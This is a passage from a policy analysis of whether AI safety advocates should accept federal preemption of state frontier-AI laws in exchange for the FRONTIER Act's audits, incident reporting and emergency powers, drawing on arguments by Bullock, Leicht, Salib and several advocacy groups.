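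The invented bargaining example can show how confident advocates must be to turn down a deal. A law with ceiling preemption gave them 5.25 points, and no deal left them with 4. Suppose they value the state authority that a floor would preserve at 3 points. They would not keep all of that gain, because industry would want better terms elsewhere in exchange for accepting a floor. With *x* at 3, the earlier formula for a floor, 4.5 + *x*/2, leaves them with 6 points. If they hold out and have a probability *p* of getting the floor, they can expect:

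- 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 4 + 2*p*.

This is more than 5.25 only if *p* is above 62.5%. With Trump in office until January 2029 and opposed to anything that leaves a patchwork, few advocates would claim to be that sure. However, the calculation assumes that they can get the ceiling deal today, which is doubtful with a month left in this Congress and the two sponsors at odds. It also assumes that state laws stay as they are while advocates wait. If states passed stricter ones, holding out would look better.

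Leicht granted in November 2025 that delay hurt the accelerationists more obviously than it hurt advocates, since regulation was popular and a vote for preemption without substantive federal rules was becoming a political liability. But he thought delay was much better for stopping a bad law than for getting a good one, so advocates might do well to accept even a "pyrrhic victory over adjournment." Advocates who expect dangerous systems within a year or two have more reason to agree than those who expect them in the 2040s.

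### What nine months of waiting bought

The offers made in 2026 pose a problem for the argument Leicht made in October 2025, because advocates who refused a deal that fall were offered a better one nine months later. Leicht had asked for light testing or light regulation of companies and was willing to give up state laws on several other subjects in return. By July 2026 the House bill included annual audits, licensed verifiers, incident reports and emergency orders, and it preempted less than he had been willing to accept.

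Some of this was luck, because nobody could have planned on Mythos. And an offer is worth nothing until Congress enacts it, whereas Ball's modest duties might have been in force by now if both sides had rushed to support them. (They might also have died in committee.)

The case for settling is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2025 because the federal proposal is better. Leicht called the FRONTIER Act "a good bill—actually worth going for, I think," in reactions collected by Lori Trahan's office. He particularly liked federal third-party evaluation, which he saw as a quick way to build expertise outside the executive branch's improvised responses and to learn how companies use their models internally.

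The worst of those improvised responses came on June 12, when the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic to give foreigners access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock considers the order the strongest reason for Congress to act. Whether or not the danger justified it, the department relied on legal powers meant for other purposes and gave the company no due process. If Congress passes nothing, he expects officials to keep handling AI risks this way. Without a deal, developers would therefore probably face more improvised federal orders as well as the state laws, and those orders should worry advocates and developers alike.

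### Correcting the bill first

Bullock's response to the June draft falls between Leicht's position and outright refusal. He believed the draft would do more harm than good as written, but thought Congress should pass it after narrowing its preemption and strengthening its federal powers.

Bullock's case for a federal law starts from the limits of what states can do. SB 53 lets a company comply by saying little about each required subject, and he cites xAI's short, general framework as an example. Under Illinois's audit requirement, developers choose and pay their auditors, who need only be competent and follow accepted standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by being undemanding. A federal agency could license auditors, set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke licenses.

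He also thinks that if AI is as dangerous as some expect, the federal government will have to do most of the serious regulating. Because it can't build the necessary expertise in a few months, he thinks it should start before the need is urgent. The weak point, as he acknowledges, is that the Commerce Department would be in charge, and Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. A poorly run program might still be useful later, since a future official who took the risks seriously would already have the legal powers.

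Bullock weighed these benefits against a drawback: the draft would preempt every state law "specifically regulating the development" of a model. No existing preemption statute uses that phrase. He expected courts to judge a state law by its effect rather than its drafters' description. The Supreme Court did this when it struck down a California ban on selling meat from mistreated pigs because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. On that reading, the draft would have preempted a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps other states' child-safety rules for chatbots.

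He thought the larger loss would have been the laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when more capable models could make stricter rules politically possible. He worried that Congress would settle on a framework suited to 2026 and never revisit it.

Bullock would have accepted what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaces state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting with federal rules on the same subjects and preempts nothing else. He predicted that an overwhelming majority of the safety community would then support the bill or stay neutral. He also wanted clear penalties for developers that ignore an auditor's findings and protection for employees who report serious dangers, even when no law has been broken.

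The July bill partly met these conditions by narrowing preemption to roughly the subjects Bullock named. But it still doesn't penalize developers for leaving a weakness unfixed, and it lacks the whistleblower protection he wanted. Its preemption is also permanent, which makes his worry about being stuck with a 2026 framework more serious. He praised the bill anyway, with reservations, and thought passing it would still be "a pretty heavy lift."

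### Who supported the July bill

Trahan's office quoted people from nine organizations praising the FRONTIER Act, but their praise doesn't necessarily mean they endorse it. Most of the safety groups among them called it the best federal proposal so far but also asked for changes.

They mostly cited outside verification and the narrower preemption. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now said the bill was imperfect but built on the work of California, New York and Illinois, and that the Hugging Face attack showed the urgency. Nat Purser of AVERI, who had been concerned about the June draft, said the narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions should inspire confidence. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI called the bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft. The Alliance for a Better Future liked the emergency powers and the focus on the most advanced systems.

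Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework yet for such verification. It had reason to, since the bill would create the market for verifiers that Fathom has been advocating. In August a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports both state and federal safety laws, argued more broadly for a federal framework in Fortune (2026).

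ARI did not endorse the bill. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the sponsors' revisions but objected that states would lose their authority immediately, while the verification market would take years to set up. Carson also disliked leaving the first decision about releasing a dangerous model to its developer, which has a strong incentive to release it.

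Bullock's prediction about one-to-one preemption was therefore mostly right. Once the sponsors narrowed the clause, several groups that had reservations about the June draft became willing to work on the bill, and even ARI softened its tone. None of the safety groups that Trahan's office quoted rejected ceiling preemption on principle. In July, at least, safety advocates disagreed largely about what a federal law should offer in return for preemption.

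## The argument for holding out

The case for turning down a preemption deal rests on four claims: copying the state laws into federal law would add little, states can keep making their own laws stricter, preemption is hard to reverse, and Congress offers better terms the longer advocates wait. Some people who make these claims would refuse any deal that limits the states, while others object only to the terms Congress has proposed so far.

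### Who refuses, and what they refuse

On June 16, 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states and both parties wrote to Congress. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort with Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican (State Senator Michael Moore's office, 2026, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*). Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who had all worked on their states' frontier laws, also signed.

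The letter's signers objected mainly to the breadth of the June draft. They feared it would override state laws on copyrighted training data, discrimination and privacy, with no federal rules to replace them. The criticism was fair on those subjects but not on frontier safety, where the draft included federal duties. The signers also said they were ready to work with Congress on a national policy. Since the July bill leaves most of those other subjects to the states, the letter is weak evidence of their view of that bill.

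Two days later, more than 130 groups sent the letter published as Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). They asked for a strong federal floor that states could build on, and wanted Congress to leave state laws alone on any subject where it did not offer much stronger protection. That condition is demanding, but it left room for Congress to override some state laws in exchange for much stronger federal ones.

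The groups also attacked the draft's distinction between developing a model, which states could not have regulated, and deploying one, which they could. A company that must stop its model from explaining how to build a bioweapon has to train it differently, so almost any rule about a model's behavior can look like a rule about development. When California considered AB 1064, a bill on AI systems that endanger children, critics claimed it would force companies to change how they train their models. The groups expected developers to make this argument in court against many state laws, and thought an attorney general with a small budget might not contest it. Section 9 of the July bill avoids most of this problem because it names three subjects instead of preempting rules on development.

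The safety groups that criticized the June draft also objected mostly to how much state law it would preempt. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which signed the groups' letter, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, complained that the draft would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum.

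Others oppose trading preemption for a federal law at all. Gabriel Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, argues that preemption should last zero years. He wants Congress to set a floor for existential safety, national security and harms that cross borders, and to let states go further. He thinks AI is too big and changes too fast for one legislature, and that several working independently will address more of it. *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws* (Steele, 2026) reports that in September, nearly half the country's attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI "immediately" and to leave state laws in place. They want a federal law but won't give up state authority to get it, so only a floor, or a law with no preemption clause, would satisfy them.

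Weinberg also calls the cost of complying with state laws "a rounding error" for the largest AI companies. If he is right, the laws do little harm to innovation, but they also give advocates little to bargain with, because a developer won't accept a tough federal audit to escape a trivial expense. Advocates who defend the state laws as cheap to comply with can therefore use them as leverage only if developers fear stricter laws later.

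Doug Fiefia's position is less clear. Keith reported that at the December panel, Fiefia said states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Section 9 divides authority in roughly that way. But Fiefia also plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, and Broadband Breakfast describes the core of that bill as the three subjects that Section 9 would bar states from regulating.

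### What a federal copy would add

In November 2025, after Dean Ball had proposed writing California's approach into federal law, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that SB 53 would make a poor national standard. The largest developers already have to comply with it, so a federal copy would require little more of them. SB 53 also requires little to begin with, and ARI quotes Newsom's statement that the law "does a little, not enough." For example, a company that discovers a serious catastrophic risk in a model people are already using has no duty under the law to reduce that risk.

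A federal copy of SB 53 might even be worth less than the original. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can update SB 53 when it becomes outdated. Congress can take years to amend a statute, even when most members agree on the change. ARI therefore wanted any federal law to let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers, what a framework must contain and which incidents companies must report.

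ARI's paper names four things that SB 53 lacks and a federal law would need. The July bill supplies most of them:

| What ARI wanted | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Verification that companies keep their commitments | No systematic check | Annual audit for large developers; licensed verifiers for very large ones |
| Standards for whether the commitments are good enough | None | Minimum requirements for frameworks, but no penalty for leaving a weakness unfixed |
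| Power to update the rules | A state agency recommends changes to the legislature | Under Secretary can update framework requirements and raise the coverage thresholds, but cannot lower them or rewrite the incident definition |
| Emergency response | None | Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model |

The claim that a federal law would add little was therefore a good argument against Ball's proposal, which offered only disclosure, but it is a poor argument against the FRONTIER Act. ARI's complaint about updating still applies, and matters more under a ceiling, because no state could correct what Congress neglected.

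Federal duties would have some value even if they resembled the state ones. Bullock doubts that a financial regulator in New York could police software companies in California as closely as the Commerce Department could. He also argues that the federal government should build expertise early, because AI could cause extremely serious national security problems within ten years, perhaps within two.

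Expertise costs money, though. According to Bullock, the June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department center that would have run the auditing program. The summary of the July bill from Lori Trahan's office lists no comparable funding for the new Under Secretary. Congress could provide it in another bill, but until it does, advocates should treat this benefit as uncertain. Many also doubt that a Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick would put much effort into enforcing the duties.

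### Room for stricter state laws

Bullock describes the three enacted laws as a foundation for later ones. Democrats are taking full control of six more state governments, so more legislatures could build on those laws in 2027. Republican states may too. Fiefia said on the December panel that Utah lawmakers are considering mandatory audits and discussing how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. He thought the public supported such audits, but his colleagues want to require them without expanding the state government.

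Illinois's audit requirement has the same weakness, so a Utah law that dealt with this conflict would improve on it, and other states could copy Utah's law. Section 9 would block such a law. It would also stop states from responding to an AI disaster with new disclosure, audit or reporting rules, even if Congress did nothing.

But new state laws may not take effect quickly. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, but New York's law will have taken about a year, and Illinois is giving developers almost eighteen months before its audits begin. A law that a new Democratic majority passes in the spring of 2027 could easily start in 2028. Large developers would have to meet the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement at about the same time if the President signed it next summer.

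A more serious problem is that advocates use the uniformity of state laws to argue against preemption. In the June letter, Demand Progress and the other groups wrote that states had deliberately harmonized the few regulatory laws they had passed, and that the patchwork that industry feared had not materialized. That was largely true of the three frontier laws, but it will become less true if states add different provisions.

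Companies' support for those laws also depends on states' restraint. OpenAI has warned states against adding much beyond the duties it endorses. A state that adopted minimum safety standards, as Gounardes proposed in New York, would probably lose that support. It would also give companies a better argument for preemption in Congress. Bullock concedes that any misguided state laws that pass while Congress waits will strengthen that argument.

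That risk is lower for advocates now than it was in 2025. From January, Democrats will be able to block a hostile preemption bill in either chamber, so a stricter state law is more likely to get developers to negotiate than to lead to a moratorium. But this protection lasts only while Democrats stay united and hold enough seats, and developers can still fight each bill in its own state. The Utah bill died without any vote in Congress.

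### How hard preemption is to undo

Bullock's history of earlier technologies supports moving slowly. Congress and the states divided authority over each one in steps, as they learned what problems it caused. He argues that nobody could have drawn a sensible boundary between state and federal authority at the start.

Electricity is one of Bullock's examples. Homes began to use it in the 1880s, and cities did most of the regulating until states began to take over in 1907. When courts struck down state rules on electricity sold across state lines, Congress filled the gap with the Federal Power Act of 1935, which gave a federal agency authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. Nobody could have planned this division in the 1880s, when a power plant could serve only customers within a few miles. If Congress had barred states from regulating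 electricity then, Bullock writes, the federal government would have ended up licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines.

Congress likewise barred state rules on airline rates, routes and services only in 1978, after both levels of government had regulated air travel for decades. It left alone state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and much else. A few years after the first flight, Congress could not have decided which level of government should regulate airport noise, because modern airports did not exist. Courts, legislatures and federal agencies worked that out later, as jets arrived and traffic grew.

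Bullock draws four rules from this history:

- Congress should preempt state law only to the extent that it supplies federal policy on the same subject.
- It should choose fairly narrow categories of state law that it already understands.
- If it wants nobody to regulate a subject, it should decide that deliberately, instead of removing state laws and promising federal ones later.
- It should leave room to move the boundary as the technology changes.

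The July bill does fairly well on the first two. It limits preemption to three subjects that it also regulates, although it also preempts state rules on those subjects for companies too small to owe any federal duties. It fails the last one because Section 9 never expires and the Under Secretary cannot return authority to the states.

One difficulty with applying this history to AI is that the boundaries for electricity and air travel took decades to settle, and advocates who fear a catastrophe in the next few years can't wait that long. Bullock also acknowledges that a polarized Congress may find it harder to preempt in small steps than its predecessors did. Weinberg points out that Congress has not passed a general privacy law in the life of the internet. If Congress acts on technology only once in a generation, a bad preemption clause could last a very long time, but advocates who pass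 up a good bill might wait just as long for another.

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the law professor Peter Salib (2025) made a simpler argument for keeping state laws. He saw no sign that Congress would offer a better law soon. He was writing in June, when no state had enacted a frontier law and the stricter version of the RAISE Act was awaiting Hochul's signature. Several writers he admired agreed that AI could cause mass deaths but opposed bills meant to prevent them. Kevin Frazier had just argued against the RAISE Act, and Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein had objected to California's SB 1047 the year before. They criticized vague terms and states' limited resources for enforcement, and preferred a federal law. Salib, who is skeptical of AI regulation in general, replied that such objections apply to almost any law.

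He also noticed that the two sides do not face the same risk from waiting. One state law cannot create a patchwork, and later states might copy it. If clashing laws did appear, Congress could preempt them then. But if Congress preempted state laws first and never wrote its own safety rules, there would be none.

Most of Salib's argument has held up. States did copy one another, although they copied California's law instead of the RAISE Act, which he was defending. Congress has still passed nothing, though he didn't foresee that a Republican and a Democrat would introduce a bill as substantial as the FRONTIER Act a year later. Advocates now have three state laws, and Congress will be just as free to preempt them in 2029 as it is today.

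But Salib's reasoning can also favor a deal. He criticized people for turning down a decent law because they could imagine a better one. Advocates who reject the July bill in favor of a floor that its Republican sponsor has not accepted could be making the same mistake. The analogy is imperfect, because New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, whereas the FRONTIER Act has not left committee.

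Supporters of a deal reply to the fear of permanent preemption that Congress can write an expiry date into the clause, and the June draft had one. Bullock, writing in November 2025, thinks even three years may be too long and suggests two, since OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT three years earlier.

An expiry date helps less if the federal duties expire with the preemption, as they would have under the June draft. Congress can also keep extending a temporary ban on state laws. It passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act in 1998 as a three-year ban on new state taxes on internet access, renewed it several times, and made it permanent in 2016. An expiry date is still much better for advocates than Section 9, because developers would have to win another vote to keep preemption in force.

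### Whether waiting improves the terms

In the summer of 2025, House Republicans wanted to block most state AI laws for ten years and offered nothing in return. By November 2026, the Democratic sponsor of the main House bill was proposing federal audits, incident reports and emergency powers while letting stricter state laws stand. Advocates who refused every offer in those sixteen months have done well so far.

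Some supporters of preemption also believe that delay works against them. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom told a panel in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption," according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). His concern was the growing number of different state laws. That concern applies less to the frontier laws, which are nearly alike, but each new one gives another governor and attorney general a law to defend.

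The offers did not improve at every step, though. Between June and July the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause but made it permanent, and they dropped the protection for whistleblowers. The June draft would have required licensed auditors to examine every large developer twice a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill requires licensed verifiers only for the very largest companies and requires an annual audit of the others by a firm that needs no license. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue would have faced licensed auditors under the draft but not under the bill.

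The improvement also probably owed more to Mythos and the midterms than to waiting. Refusing earlier deals left advocates free to benefit from these events, but that is no reason to expect equally helpful ones in 2027. The next offer could be worse if a year passes without a frightening incident, or if a badly written state law is widely ridiculed.

Trahan has outlined the floor, but the people who would have to agree to it have not yet offered it. The White House framework of March 2026 treats AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A federal floor would leave states free to do so. A bill with a floor would need some Republican votes in the Senate and would then face Trump's veto. These obstacles fit Leicht's view that delay works better for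 stopping a bad law than for getting a good one.

In June, Trahan told reporters that "something needs to happen this year," according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). The year is nearly over and no bill has passed. None of the three speakers on the December panel predicted a comprehensive law within twelve months. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one, Alan Butler of EPIC did not expect a bill to become law by then, and Matt Schruers of CCIA expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. By holding out, safety advocates at least avoid breaking with the unions and child-safety groups whose help they may need against a worse bill.

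The invented bargaining example can show what the lost time costs. A ceiling deal gave advocates 5.25 points, no deal gave them 4, and a floor gave them 6 if they valued state authority at 3. Treat these now as points per year, and suppose that advocates refuse a ceiling today and get a floor in two years, after Trump leaves office:

- While they wait, they lose 1.25 points a year, or 2.5 in total.
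- Once they have the floor, they gain 0.75 points a year over the ceiling.
- They need another three years and four months to recover what they lost.

On these numbers, holding out does not become better than accepting the ceiling until about the spring of 2032. Advocates should accept the ceiling if they expect the greatest danger before then and hold out if they expect it later.

The result depends heavily on what states do in the meantime. If stricter state laws raised the advocates' position without a deal from 4 points to 5, the advocates would lose only half a point in total by waiting, and they would recover it within eight months of getting the floor. If the floor never came, they would keep losing a quarter of a point every year.

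The example overstates the ceiling's value because it ignores the delay before the federal duties begin. It also overstates the value of holding out by treating a floor in early 2029 as certain. For that to happen, Democrats would have to keep Congress and win the presidency in 2028, or persuade a Republican president to sign a bill that Trump would probably refuse.
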